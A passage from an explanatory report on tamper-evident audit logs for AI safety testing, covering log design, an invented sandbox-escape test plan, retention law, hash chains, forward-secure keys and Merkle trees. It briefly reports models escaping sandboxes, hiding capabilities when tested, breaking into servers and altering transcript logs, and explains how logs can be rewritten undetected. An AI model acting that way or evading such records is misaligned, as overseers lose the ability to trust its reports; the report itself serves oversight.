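| Cost of destroying at scale | Rises with every page; machines jam and break | Almost the same for one file or a million, if one person controls every copy |
| Traces left by alteration | Handwriting, ink, the wrong letterhead | Often none in the file; older versions and access logs may show it |
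| Traces left by deletion | Strips, ash, gaps in numbered files, witnesses | Sometimes a log entry or a gap in numbering, sometimes nothing |
| Volume | About 11,000 documents from the Tehran embassy | Potentially millions of log entries a day |
| Automatic expiry | Rare; someone has to remove the paper | Common; software deletes old records on a schedule |
| Software needed to read it | None | Always, and often a key as well |

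Digital records are arguably harder to destroy than paper ones, because computers copy them constantly, often without the user noticing. A log from an AI safety test, for example, may pass through a monitoring system, an analyst's laptop and a cloud provider's backups. Removing it means finding every copy, and an outsider can store a duplicate at very little cost.

But digital records are easier than paper to change without a trace. Hall had to retype whole pages, and she gave herself away by using new letterhead. An administrator who changes "fail" to "pass" in a text file leaves no handwriting and can usually reset the file's date too. The change may then spread to the copies, because many systems keep them identical by overwriting the old version. Software could make the same change in a million entries in seconds.

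Which argument applies depends mostly on who controls the copies. Ten copies give an auditor little more protection than one if the same administrator can edit them all. Even one copy held by someone else can expose deletions and alterations, as long as it predates them and its holder can still read it. Anyone who knows English can read a page from the Tehran embassy, but reading a training log from 2026 may require a program that its developer stopped maintaining in 2028.

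### The cases nobody hears about

The cases from Tehran, Berlin and Washington probably make destroying records look less reliable than it is. When destruction works, it often leaves no document, scandal or case to study.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 organisations try to destroy incriminating records and 10 fail. Nine of the 10 failures become public because the documents turn up. Only nine of the 90 successes become public, through a confession for instance. A historian would then know of 18 cases, half of them failures, although the true failure rate is one in ten. More generally, if *f* is the true share of failures, *p* the chance that a failure becomes known and *q* the chance that a success does, the share of failures among the known cases is *fp* / (*fp* + (1 − *f*)*q*). This share overstates *f* whenever *p* is greater than *q*.

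The same bias exists within the cases. Nobody reassembled the third of the CIA station's papers that went through the disintegrator, so they are not part of the legend. The Stasi also left a few thousand bags of paper that its machines had cut into tiny pieces. Archivists judged them beyond repair and discarded them in 1991. In The World's radio interview *Recovering East German Stasi Documents* (2013), the presenter asked whether whatever had gone through the shredders was lost, and the answer was "Pretty much." The 16,000 bags are famous because they hold what the Stasi had not finished destroying. In early 1990, East Germany's interim authorities also approved the destruction of the foreign intelligence service's records. The Bundesarchiv still has no exact figure for how much the Stasi destroyed.

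So a developer or regulator cannot use these cases to estimate how often deleted logs will come to light. But one good example is enough to show that a particular safeguard or method of destruction can fail. The cases also show how the failures happened, and investigators can look for the same causes elsewhere. The disintegrator jammed when it was needed, and two people in a hurry overlooked an envelope on a desk. Similarly, a company's deletion script can stop halfway or miss a folder.

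The Shredder Challenge has an advantage over the historical cases because DARPA chose the documents before anyone knew whether they could be reassembled. Its results also include the thousands of teams that solved nothing. It tested only five documents, cut by commercial shredders. The same approach would work for logs, where an auditor could have someone delete a known set of test entries and count how many deletions the checks detect.

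## Deciding what to record and how long to keep it

Backups, hashes and outside copies can protect only what somebody recorded. An audit log's designer must therefore first choose which events to record, which fields to include in each entry and when entries may be deleted.

### Events and fields

Ojewale and colleagues have published a detailed audit log design for language models. Every entry records its number, the time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment involved. A separate field holds details specific to the event. Two hashes tie each entry to the one before it, and the writer can add a digital signature. Because training, testing and release entries share the same identifiers, an auditor can pull out every entry about one model and read them in order.

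The table below gives a workable minimum. The rows for training and deployment mostly follow Ojewale and colleagues. The safety-testing row goes further, because the event types they name include one for evaluation results but none for registering an evaluation's plan or excluding a run.

| Log | Events | Details to add to the core fields |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Dataset approved; run started and ended; model version saved; exception granted for a data source | Code version, settings, filtering rules, computing used, hash of the saved model |
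| Deployment | Release approved; version released, changed or withdrawn; safeguard changed or triggered; incident opened or closed | Standing instructions to the model, safeguard versions, which users are affected, who can reverse the release |
| Safety testing | Plan registered or amended; run started and ended; score given; run excluded; results signed off | Plan and run numbers, hashes of the model, prompts and settings, location of the transcript, who or what scored it |

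Some entries record human decisions. In Ojewale and colleagues' design, a manager can enter an approval, a waiver (permission to skip a usual control) or an attestation (a formal statement, for example that an evaluation was complete). Each entry names the person responsible and gives the reason and any limits, such as the countries where a release may go ahead. Their software prompts the manager for this information and writes it to the same log as the training program's entries, so an auditor can see whether an approval came before or after a release.

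When an AI agent does the work, the field for who acted should identify both the agent's model version and the person who started the agent. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on research priorities from a meeting in Singapore, observe that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. If an agent runs a test, scores it and writes the entry from an employee's account, the work will otherwise be attributed to the employee.

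Leaving out a field can also undermine the cryptography. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) describes a method that turns each event into a fixed number of hashes, usually 8 to 12, and signs them together. The method works only if any two different events differ in at least one of the hashed fields. Kao proves that, with *k* fields, an attacker's chance of making one record fit two different events is at most *k* times the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash, which is negligible.

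The proof does not help if the designer forgot a field. Suppose the entry for a test run leaves out the version of the misuse filter. A run with the filter on and a run with it off could then produce the same record, so nobody could later tell from it which one took place. Kao also lists suppressing evidence as something an attacker might try, but the three properties in the paper's proofs do not cover events that nobody recorded.

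### A safety test from plan to release

Test plan 16, the invented sandbox test from the opening section, shows how these entries relate to each other. The company has decided beforehand that the model needs extra safeguards if it escapes two or more times in 20 runs.

| Date in 2026 | Entry |
|---|---|
| 28 April, 15:30 | Plan 16 registered. Twenty runs of up to two hours. The model succeeds if it reads a marked file outside the sandbox. Two successes trigger extra safeguards. Only equipment failure justifies excluding a run. |
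| 1 May, 18:10 | Model 4.2 fixed for testing. Hashes of the model, prompts and sandbox settings recorded. |
| 2 May, 11:05 | Run 3. Attempt fails. Transcript in file 7731. |
| 2 May, 14:20 | Run 7 stops after 40 minutes because of a power failure. Excluded; run 21 will replace it. |
| 2 May, 16:45 | Run 12. Attempt succeeds. |
| 3 May, 10:30 | Run 17. Attempt succeeds. |
| 4 May, 09:15 | Run 17 excluded. Reason: sandbox wrongly configured. Run 22 will replace it. |
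| 6 May, 12:00 | Scores final. 22 runs started, 20 counted, one success counted. |
| 11 May, 10:00 | Head of safety testing signs off. One tester's objection to excluding run 17 attached. |
| 8 June, 16:00 | Release approved on the basis of plan 16, with cyber-misuse filter version 12 on. |
| 9 June, 17:40 | Model 4.2 replaces 4.1 for all users. Its hash matches the one recorded on 1 May. |

The company could publish a summary reporting one escape in 20 runs, which would be accurate but incomplete. The log shows a second escape, which would have triggered the extra safeguards if counted. It also shows that the team excluded run 17 the day after seeing the result, for a reason the plan did not allow.

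The team may still have been right to exclude run 17, because a sandbox that was left open is a poor test of whether a model can break out of a secure one. But the entry of 1 May lets an auditor check the explanation. If run 17 used the same settings as every other run, the fault affected all of them and cannot justify excluding only the one that went badly. If its settings had a different hash, the explanation becomes more plausible, and the auditor can ask who changed them.

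The model's hash ties the test to the release, and the hash of the prompts prevents anyone from claiming later that the test was harder than it was. The company still has to keep the prompts and transcripts themselves.

### Why the plan comes first

Chance makes selective reporting easy. Suppose the model's true success rate is 10% per run. In 20 runs, the probability of no more than one success is

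0.9²⁰ + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.39.

A single test would therefore miss the threshold of two successes about 39% of the time. If the company runs the whole test five times and reports only the most favorable result, the probability that at least one test clears the model rises to 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92%. The company doesn't have to falsify any scores to do this, and an outsider who sees only the reported test can't detect the other four.

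Medical journals have dealt with a similar problem since 2005 by requiring researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients. A registered plan for an AI test should fix the number of runs, the definition of success, the threshold and the permitted reasons for exclusion. If the team changes the plan, it registers an amendment and leaves the old version in place.

Run numbers can reveal missing records, provided that a program issues each number when a run starts. If the testers write an entry only after a run has finished, they can abandon a bad run halfway and leave no trace. Every number also needs a closing entry, even if it only records that the run crashed or someone cancelled it. Otherwise an unused number will look the same as a deleted record, as it did in the National Security Council's System IV index.

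A registered plan could also settle whether a model's deception is legally reportable. Under the New York and Illinois laws discussed below, developers must report incidents in which a model deceives them to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The laws exclude deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior", so a company that discovers such deception will have a reason to describe the episode as a test of that kind. A plan would give that description much support only if it was dated before the episode.

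A team can get around registration by trying the test informally and registering the plan only after seeing a good result. To make this harder, the system that allocates computing time can assign a number to every job that loads the model, whether or not a plan exists. Some unplanned testing is legitimate, because people looking for unknown dangers cannot specify in advance what they will find. They can label those runs exploratory and still log them. A plan also doesn't help if the model recognises that it is being tested and hides what it can do, a problem that Bengio and colleagues also raise. The transcripts may contain signs of this, which is another reason to keep all of them.

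### Would a log have saved the presidential finding?

The presidential finding that Poindexter tore up in November 1986 is a hard test for this design. Suppose a clerk outside his office had registered it on the day Reagan signed it, recording its number, date, title and, in a modern version, a hash. Within days, investigators would have seen that a registered document was missing, and Poindexter would have had to explain why.

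They still could not have read the finding. The embarrassing part was its wording, which they could have recovered only from a full copy kept somewhere else.

The larger problem is that Poindexter might never have sent it to the clerk, because it concerned a secret operation. A register that relies on people to report the documents they hold will tend to omit the most important ones.

One remedy is to block an action until its log entry exists. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a high-risk system could require a logged approval before any deployment. A developer can build this into its release software, so that model 4.2 cannot reach users until someone has entered the approval of 8 June. But this would have failed in 1985, because officials went ahead with the missile shipment before Reagan signed the finding. An engineer at a frontier developer could do the same by bypassing the release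 software in an emergency. Each bypass therefore has to create its own log entry automatically, and the approval that follows should carry the date it was actually given.

### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the main laws on frontier AI expressly requires a tamper-evident log of safety tests. Most of their record-keeping duties cover documents written for publication or for a regulator.

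New York came closest to requiring a proper test record. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, required large developers to record the specific tests and results behind their safety assessments, where reasonably possible. The records had to be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the procedure. Developers had to keep them for as long as the model was deployed plus five years, along with the full safety protocol and the date of every revision.

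Neither clause survived. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature repealed and replaced the whole article in amendments she signed on 27 March 2026. A developer must now publish certain safety documents and may redact them to protect trade secrets or security. It must keep the redacted information for five years.

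That duty covers only text the company redacts. A company that blacks out a paragraph about run 17 must keep the paragraph, but if it publishes a summary that never mentions run 17, the clause does not require it to keep the transcript.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same five-year rule for redacted information. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. A framework here is a company's published account of how it manages catastrophic risks.

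New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the RAISE Act, so it could conceivably bring back some form of test record by regulation. California's law gives its agency no such broad power. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November.

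The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the company must keep the full report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years. But the company may stop the auditor from copying, keeping or removing materials, and may restrict note-taking. An auditor who returns a year later may therefore have no way to tell whether a log has changed. Letting the auditor keep a hash of the log would solve this without revealing the log's contents.

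The New York and Illinois laws could also improve records indirectly, because both require large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. In New York, the attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that breaks its framework, but the list of punishable violations does not include failing to keep redacted information. A promise in the framework to register test plans and log every run would therefore probably be easier to enforce than the state's rule on retaining redacted information.

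The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems with high-risk uses, such as hiring. Ojewale and colleagues point to Article 12, which requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Providers must keep those logs for at least six months and the technical documentation for ten years. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most such uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

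The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model and what the results were. A company based outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. Someone outside the company therefore holds at least one copy, though the company still writes the documentation.

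Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models make more specific commitments. They agree to keep detailed descriptions of their safety evaluations, results and safeguards for at least ten years after release, and records of serious incidents for at least five. But the company writes these descriptions itself, so it could leave out the four abandoned tests in the earlier calculation unless somebody asked for the underlying runs.

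The six companies' pledges to the White House come under the White House Accord of September 2026. A logging requirement would naturally belong in the accord's planned standards for internal controls.

| Rules | What the developer must keep | For how long | Tamper evidence required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs; technical documentation | At least 6 months; 10 years | Not expressly |
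| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation of training, testing and results | 10 years, for an EU representative's copy | Not expressly |
| EU code of practice | Descriptions of evaluations and safeguards; incident records | At least 10 years; at least 5 years | Not expressly |
| California SB 53 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | No |
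| Illinois SB 315 | Redacted information; full audit report | 5 years; deployment plus 5 years | No |
| White House Accord | No log requirement reported | None reported | None reported |

Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the New York and California acts could be prime targets for a federal effort to override state AI rules. For now, though, the firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) observes that the three states together have set what amounts to a national standard. A company that meets only this standard could lawfully delete many of the records that would show whether its published safety claims were true.

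### Choosing a retention period

Iran–Contra suggests that keeping a record for five years from its date is not long enough. In late 1991 and 1992, Walsh's office obtained the notes of the meeting of 24 November 1986. Under a five-year rule, the officials who took them could properly have thrown them away in November 1991.

Keeping records for as long as a model is deployed, plus five years, is better because the five years start only when the company withdraws the model. But the Illinois act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access mainly for research, development or evaluation. The five years therefore have no starting point if a company uses a model only internally, or tests it, finds it dangerous and never releases it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test, which suggests how serious an event can be without any deployment.

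A developer could reasonably keep training and safety-test logs for ten years after anyone in the company last used the model, which would usually cover the EU's ten-year periods. It should keep the test transcripts and the model for the same time, because an outsider cannot repeat a test without the model. It should keep ordinary users' conversations for a much shorter time to protect their privacy. The log should also record the retention rules and every change to them, as Ojewale and colleagues recommend, although they don't specify how long the retention period should be. An auditor can then check whether a missing file was deleted on schedule. The developer must keep any records covered by a preservation order, even if the schedule calls for deleting them.

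### What a billion entries would cost

Storage space is a weak excuse for keeping too little. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so a billion of them take up 32 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Each entry in Kao's design has 8 to 12 hashes and a 64-byte signature, so a billion entries take up between 320 and 448 gigabytes.

Kao's own estimate is higher, at a few gigabytes per million entries, or a few terabytes per billion. The hashes and signatures take up less than half a gigabyte per million entries, so most of the rest is presumably other data and database overhead. Even at the higher estimate, a billion entries would fit on one large hard disk.

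Full content takes far more space, and the amount depends on what an entry contains. The last column below assumes a price of $20 per terabyte per month, roughly what large cloud companies have charged for ordinary storage.

| What the company keeps for a billion entries | Size | Cost of one copy per month |
|---|---|---|
| One hash each | 32 GB | Under $1 |
| Kao's fixed-size records, with overhead | A few TB | Under $200 |
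| Short conversations of 10 kilobytes, about 1,700 words | 10 TB | $200 |
| Long agent transcripts of 1 megabyte | 1,000 TB | $20,000 |

The most expensive row comes to $2.4 million over ten years for each copy. That is small for a company with billions in revenue, and compression would reduce it considerably. Saved models would add to the total. If each tested version took up 2 terabytes, 100 versions would need 200 terabytes, which would cost $4,000 a month.

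Computing the records would not be a serious obstacle either. Kao's prototype produced about 280,000 records a second on a 16-core server, so a billion would take about an hour. The test used artificial events, and a real system would also have to collect data from many machines. Searching and interpreting the log would probably cost more than storing it.

### Privacy and deletion

People who use a chatbot may tell it about their health, their marriages or their employers. Under EU data protection law, they can often require a company to erase what it holds about them. A log whose entries nobody may ever delete seems to conflict with that right.

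A developer can avoid most of the conflict by storing the text of conversations separately from the log. Each log entry contains the time, the model version, any safety warnings and a hash of the conversation. When a user asks for deletion, the developer erases the text, leaves the original entry unchanged and adds a new one, such as this invented example: "14 August 2026, 10:02. Content of entry 5,210,664 erased. Reason: user request."

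The hash needs extra protection because people can guess short texts. If a message is just a ten-digit phone number, there are only ten billion possibilities, and a good graphics card can hash all of them in seconds to find the match. The company can prevent this by adding a salt, a long random value, to the message before hashing it. Anyone who wants to test a guess then needs the salt too. The size of a record can also hint at its contents. Kao points out that an unusually large entry in a hospital's log might indicate a medical scan, and avoids this by making every record the same size.

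When the company erases the text, it also has to decide whether to keep the salt. If it destroys the salt, nobody can use the hash to test guesses about the text, but an auditor can no longer check a user's saved copy of the conversation against the log. If it keeps the salt, the auditor can check the copy, but anyone else who obtains the salt can test guesses too. European regulators may then regard the hash as personal data. Destroying the salt is the better default for ordinary conversations. For those connected with a safety incident, the company could give the salt to an independent party for a fixed period.

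Either way, the log still shows how many conversations the company erased, when and for what stated reason, but not what the model said. The auditor therefore cannot score those conversations again or find harm that the company's filters missed at the time. A company could also erase awkward conversations and falsely record that the users had asked for it. To check for this, the auditor could take a sample of deletion entries and ask for the users' original requests, though those are personal data too.

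Privacy is a much weaker reason for deleting safety tests. The prompts in plan 16 came from the company's own staff, and the transcripts record a model attacking a sandbox. If the company cites a user's privacy to explain a missing test transcript, an auditor should ask what personal data the transcript contained. Training data is harder to handle because a dataset may include details about millions of people. Removing one person's details creates a new version with a new hash, and the company can no longer prove everything the old version contained. With a Merkle tree, an auditor can still check the remaining parts.

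### Will people stop writing things down?

A permanent log may make people more careful about what they write, or lead them to write nothing. An engineer who expects a hostile lawyer to read her words years later may raise a concern by phone instead. Iran–Contra lends this objection some support. If North and Poindexter had known about the backup tapes, they would probably have kept their most damaging exchanges off the computer, and people who know about a log can do the same.

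The objection is much weaker for entries that machines write, because a program can number run 17 and save its transcript whether or not the testers are candid. It is stronger for discussion, so a developer should not log every draft and chat message. For a decision, it is enough to record who made it, when, a short reason and any objection. Some people will want that record, such as the tester who objected to excluding run 17 and is better off with a dated entry than with a colleague's memory.

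The notes of the meeting of 24 November 1986 were valuable because they recorded what officials told one another, which a list of decisions would have left out. Ojewale and colleagues warn of the opposite danger, that a company may use its logs to watch its workers. They recommend that logs favour metadata over raw text and that access to the logs also be open to audit. Staff are more likely to write frankly if they can see who has read the logs.

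Restricting access to a log does not remove the legal risk, because a court or regulator can still demand it. A company that runs 200 safety tests and records every failure gives its opponents more to find than a company that runs ten, so it may decide that testing less is safer. Better software cannot change that incentive, but requiring every large developer to run and record the same tests would reduce it. New York's original clause covered only the recording, and only for tests that the act or the company's own protocol called for. Since the clause's repeal, a developer that keeps thorough records in the United States does so largely by choice, and takes on a legal risk that a less careful competitor avoids.

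## Making changes and deletions show

The simplest audit log is a text file to which a program adds a line for each event. Suppose a developer runs four safety tests and logs the percentage of harmful requests that the model refused in each: 91, 88, 62 and 90. An administrator can change 62 to 92 without leaving a trace in the file. Numbering the entries makes a deletion slightly harder to hide, but someone who deletes entry 3 can renumber entry 4.

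Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, described a laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages. Removing or replacing a page will probably leave a visible sign. A digital file has no binding, so they proposed making each record depend on the one before it.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ)

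Here *e*ₙ is the content of entry *n*, *h*ₙ is its hash, H is a hash method such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data before hashing them. The first entry has no predecessor, so the designer chooses a fixed starting value. Ojewale and colleagues' software uses the word "GENESIS".

SHA-256 is tedious to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy hash. It multiplies the previous hash by 7 and the new score by 13, adds the results and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 0.

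| Entry | Score | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 7 × 0 + 13 × 91 = 1,183 | 183 |
| 2 | 88 | 7 × 183 + 13 × 88 = 2,425 | 425 |
| 3 | 62 | 7 × 425 + 13 × 62 = 3,781 | 781 |
| 4 | 90 | 7 × 781 + 13 × 90 = 6,637 | 637 |

If the administrator changes the third score to 92, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 171 for entry 3, while the log still has 781. Changing the stored hash to 171 as well moves the mismatch to entry 4, where the calculation now gives 367 instead of 637. Deleting entry 3 also leaves a mismatch, because entry 4 would then follow directly from the hash 425, and its own hash should be 145 instead of 637.

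The toy hash has only 1,000 possible values, so a forger could easily find other data with the same hash. Finding such a match is impractical with SHA-256.

Haber and Stornetta designed their chain for a time-stamping service whose customers did not have to trust it. Each customer received a certificate containing the time, the hash of the document and information from the previous certificate. To back-date a document, the service would have had to change certificates that other customers already held. But Haber and Stornetta warned that a time-stamp shows only that a document existed by a certain time. An engineer who gets a bad test result on Monday can still wait until Friday to log it.

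### Rewriting the whole chain

After changing the score and the hash of entry 3, the administrator can defeat the chain by also replacing 637 with 367 in entry 4. Every calculation then works, and only someone who wrote down 637 earlier can tell that the log has changed.

Haber and Stornetta recognised this weakness. The only way they saw to cheat was to prepare a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. That would have been difficult in their system, because many customers held parts of the chain. A developer writes every entry in its own log, so it could prepare a fake chain without anyone's help.

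Rebuilding a hash chain takes little time. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, found that a software library took about 39 microseconds (millionths of a second) to record each event in a hash-chained log of 100,000. At that speed, someone with access to the file could rebuild the whole chain in about four seconds, or a chain of a billion entries in about 11 hours on one processor core. Nakrani acknowledges that the library cannot by itself stop someone who controls the storage from doing this.

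Cutting off the end of the log is easier still. If the administrator removes entry 4, the remaining hashes, 183, 425 and 781, still form a valid chain. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a chain by editing and deleting entries at ten places in a log of 10,000. The chain exposed the tampering everywhere except at the last entry, which had no later entry to check it against. This gap matters because, straight after an incident, the last entries may be the ones that describe it.

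Both tricks fail if someone outside the company has recorded that the log had four entries and ended in 637.

### Signatures and keys that expire

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone with the matching public key can check. The developer can sign the latest hash together with the number of entries and the time, which produces a signed log head. The signature covers every earlier entry, because changing any of them would change the latest hash. An administrator who can edit the log but doesn't have the private key can still replace 637 with 367, but can't sign the new head.

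The signature also makes it hard for the developer to deny issuing a head. Suppose an auditor holds a signed head giving 637 for the first four entries, and the developer later presents a signed head giving 367 for the same four entries. The two signatures are evidence that the developer, or someone with its key, produced two versions of the log.

A signature gives much less protection once an intruder takes over the machine that holds the key, because the intruder can rewrite the chain from the first entry and sign the result. At an AI company, the intruder could be one of the company's own models, since the agents that METR's investigators studied at OpenAI had tried to alter transcript logs.

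The remedy is to keep replacing the key and destroying the old one. Several people developed this idea independently in the late 1990s. Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, the first version of which dates from 1998, worked out the theory. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gave a full design in 1998. Its core works as follows:

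1. The logging machine starts with a secret key, *k*₁, and a trusted party elsewhere keeps a copy.
2. The machine writes entry 1 and uses *k*₁ to compute an authentication code for the chain up to that point. Nobody can compute the right code without the key.
3. The machine computes the next key, *k*₂ = H(*k*₁), and erases *k*₁.
4. It repeats these steps for every entry, with a new key each time.

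An intruder who arrives after entry 4 finds only *k*₅. Changing the score in entry 3 would require a new code made with *k*₃, which the intruder cannot practically recover from *k*₅ because that would mean reversing a hash. The intruder can delete old entries but cannot write valid replacements. The intruder also cannot cut the log short and make it look properly closed, because a closing entry at that point would need an old key. The trusted party can compute every key from *k*₁ and so check every code.

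Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that an intruder who takes over the logging machine controls everything it writes from then on. They also noted that cryptography cannot physically prevent deletion, and that preventing it requires something like a write-once disk or a paper printout. Even with their method, tampering cannot be detected until the logging machine next communicates with the trusted one.

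They also proposed that several machines record each other's latest hashes in their own logs. At a frontier developer, the safety-testing log could record the training log's latest hash every hour, and vice versa. An intruder who rewrote one log would then have to rewrite the other too. This would do little to stop senior managers who control both teams.

The company is harder to guard against than an intruder, because if it keeps a copy of *k*₁, it can recompute every later key and forge any entry. If an auditor holds the only copy instead, the auditor can forge entries. The cryptographer Jason Holt adapted the method to public-key signatures, which let an auditor check entries without being able to make them. Kelsey, in a message quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), called this version far more practical. It still depends on the company destroying its old private keys,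 and an outsider usually cannot confirm that no copy remains. Replacing keys is therefore a good defence against hackers and misbehaving models, but it is no substitute for a witness (an independent party that keeps the signed heads) when the threat is the company that owns the log.

### Merkle trees

Checking a long chain takes a lot of work. To confirm that entry 3 belongs to a log of a billion entries, an auditor has to recompute every hash from entry 3 to the head. Nakrani measured a checking time of 12 microseconds per entry, so this would take more than three hours. In the simple chain above, the auditor would also need the full content of every later entry to recompute the hashes.

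A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) brought such trees to time-stamping in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*. They credited the trees to Ralph Merkle, who had used them in 1980 for a directory of encryption keys. The program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. This last hash, called the root, depends on every entry.

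Suppose the developer runs four more tests, and the eight scores are now 91, 88, 62, 90, 85, 83, 94 and 87. For a single score, the same toy hash multiplies the score by 13 and keeps the last three digits. For a pair of hashes, it multiplies the left one by 7 and the right one by 13, adds the products and keeps the last three digits.

| Level | Hashes, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Single entries | 183, 144, 806, 170, 105, 79, 222, 131 |
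| Pairs | 153 (entries 1–2), 852 (3–4), 762 (5–6), 257 (7–8) |
| Groups of four | 147 (entries 1–4), 675 (5–8) |
| Root | 804 |

For example, the hashes of entries 3 and 4 are 806 and 170. The hash of the pair is 852, the last three digits of 7 × 806 + 13 × 170 = 7,852.

**Proving that an entry is in the log.** An auditor holds the root, 804, and wants to check that entry 3 recorded a score of 62. The company supplies the entry and three hashes: 170, 153 and 675. The auditor then works up the tree:

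1. The score of 62 gives 806.
2. 806 and 170 give 852.
3. 153 and 852 give 147.
4. 147 and 675 give 804, which matches the root.

If the company claimed that the score was 92, the same steps would give 234. The auditor can do this check, called an inclusion proof, without seeing the other seven entries.

**Proving that nobody rewrote the earlier entries.** Suppose the auditor had also saved the root when the log had only six entries. That root was 935, made by combining 147, for the first four entries, with 762, for the next two. The root is now 804, and the auditor wants to know whether the company only added entries or also changed old ones.

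The company supplies a consistency proof made up of the hashes 147, 762 and 257. The auditor combines 147 with 762 and gets the old root, 935, then combines 762 with 257 to get 675, and 147 with 675 to get the new root, 804. Both roots are computed from the same 147 and 762, so the first six entries are the same in both logs. If the company had changed entry 3 in the meantime, it would have needed hashes that fitted both roots. With SHA-256, that would mean finding two different inputs with the same hash.

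Crosby and Wallach developed this method in their 2009 paper *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* for growing logs kept by an owner nobody trusts. They pointed out that a tree protects only one version of a log. Without consistency proofs, the owner could produce a new valid tree every day, each recording a different history.

Certificate Transparency, an internet standard published in 2013, uses the same two kinds of proof on a large scale. Its logs list the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so a website's owner can look for certificates that someone else has obtained in the site's name. The logs are public, and many people have a reason to search them for false entries. A developer's safety-testing log will be mostly confidential, which means far fewer people will be able to spot a false entry.

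### A billion entries

Doubling the length of a log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. With eight entries, a proof needs three hashes. With about a thousand it needs 10, and with about a million it needs 20. A billion entries require 30, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. At 32 bytes each, those 30 hashes total 960 bytes, less than the text of a short email. A consistency proof is about the same size.

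Crosby and Wallach built a prototype and tested it on 80 million events. Proving that a given event was in the log took 3 kilobytes of data, whereas a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. The proof was larger than 27 bare hashes, presumably because a working proof includes other data. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when another machine did the signing.

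A tree can also provide tamper evidence for a log with a retention period. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the owner can delete old entries under agreed rules and prove that it deleted nothing else. The owner keeps the hashes higher up the tree, so the remaining entries still lead to the same root.

If a log has to last ten years or more, its hash method may become insecure in that time. In 1992 Bayer and colleagues cited MD4 as a hash method that seemed reasonably secure. Within four years a researcher had found different inputs with the same MD4 hash. Bayer and colleagues had already proposed time-stamping old records again with a better method before the old one fails. The new stamp has to cover both the document and its old certificate. Haber and Stornetta's 1991 paper had suggested renewing the certificate alone, and the 1992 paper corrected the mistake. A developer that moves to a new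 hash method should likewise hash all its old entries again, since signing the old root with a new key would leave the log dependent on the old hash method.

### Details that can break a log

Two programs have to write the same entry identically. If one writes a score as 0.9 and the other as 0.90, the hashes will differ even though nobody has tampered with the entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this with a data format that fixes the order of the fields and the way to write numbers.

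The program also has to distinguish entries from pairs when it hashes them. Otherwise someone could present the hash of a pair as the hash of a single entry. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) prevents this by adding one label to entries and another to pairs before hashing.

Some trees pair the hashes at every level and repeat the last one if their number is odd. A log with three entries can then have the same root as a log with those three entries and a second copy of the third. Beshane's prototype therefore checks each proof against a signed count of the entries. A developer can avoid many of these mistakes by using existing software such as Trillian, which transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains using a tree of four records.

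### Logging systems built for AI

Several recent systems apply these methods to AI, and their measurements suggest that speed is no longer a good reason to keep an unprotected log. Nakrani's AuditWeave links each conclusion that an AI system helps to reach with the documents and calculations behind it. In a test with 10,000 events, recording an event in its hash chain took 22 microseconds, 93 times as long as adding it to a plain list in memory. But a single call to an AI model typically takes far longer, tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

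Nakrani also tampered with the log 2,000 times, by editing, reordering, deleting or inserting events, and the software detected every case. This result is weaker than it sounds because the attacker never went on to recompute the rest of the chain, which a competent insider would do.

The Agent Flight Recorder, which Bindschaedler and colleagues built, logs each step an AI agent takes. An entry records the action the model proposed, the safety rules a program checked, any human approval, the command that actually ran and its effects. It also lists the sources the agent consulted, the software versions and any other agent that requested the action. The recorder combines a hash chain with a Merkle tree for every 100 events, and publishes a hash for each batch on a blockchain, a shared public ledger.

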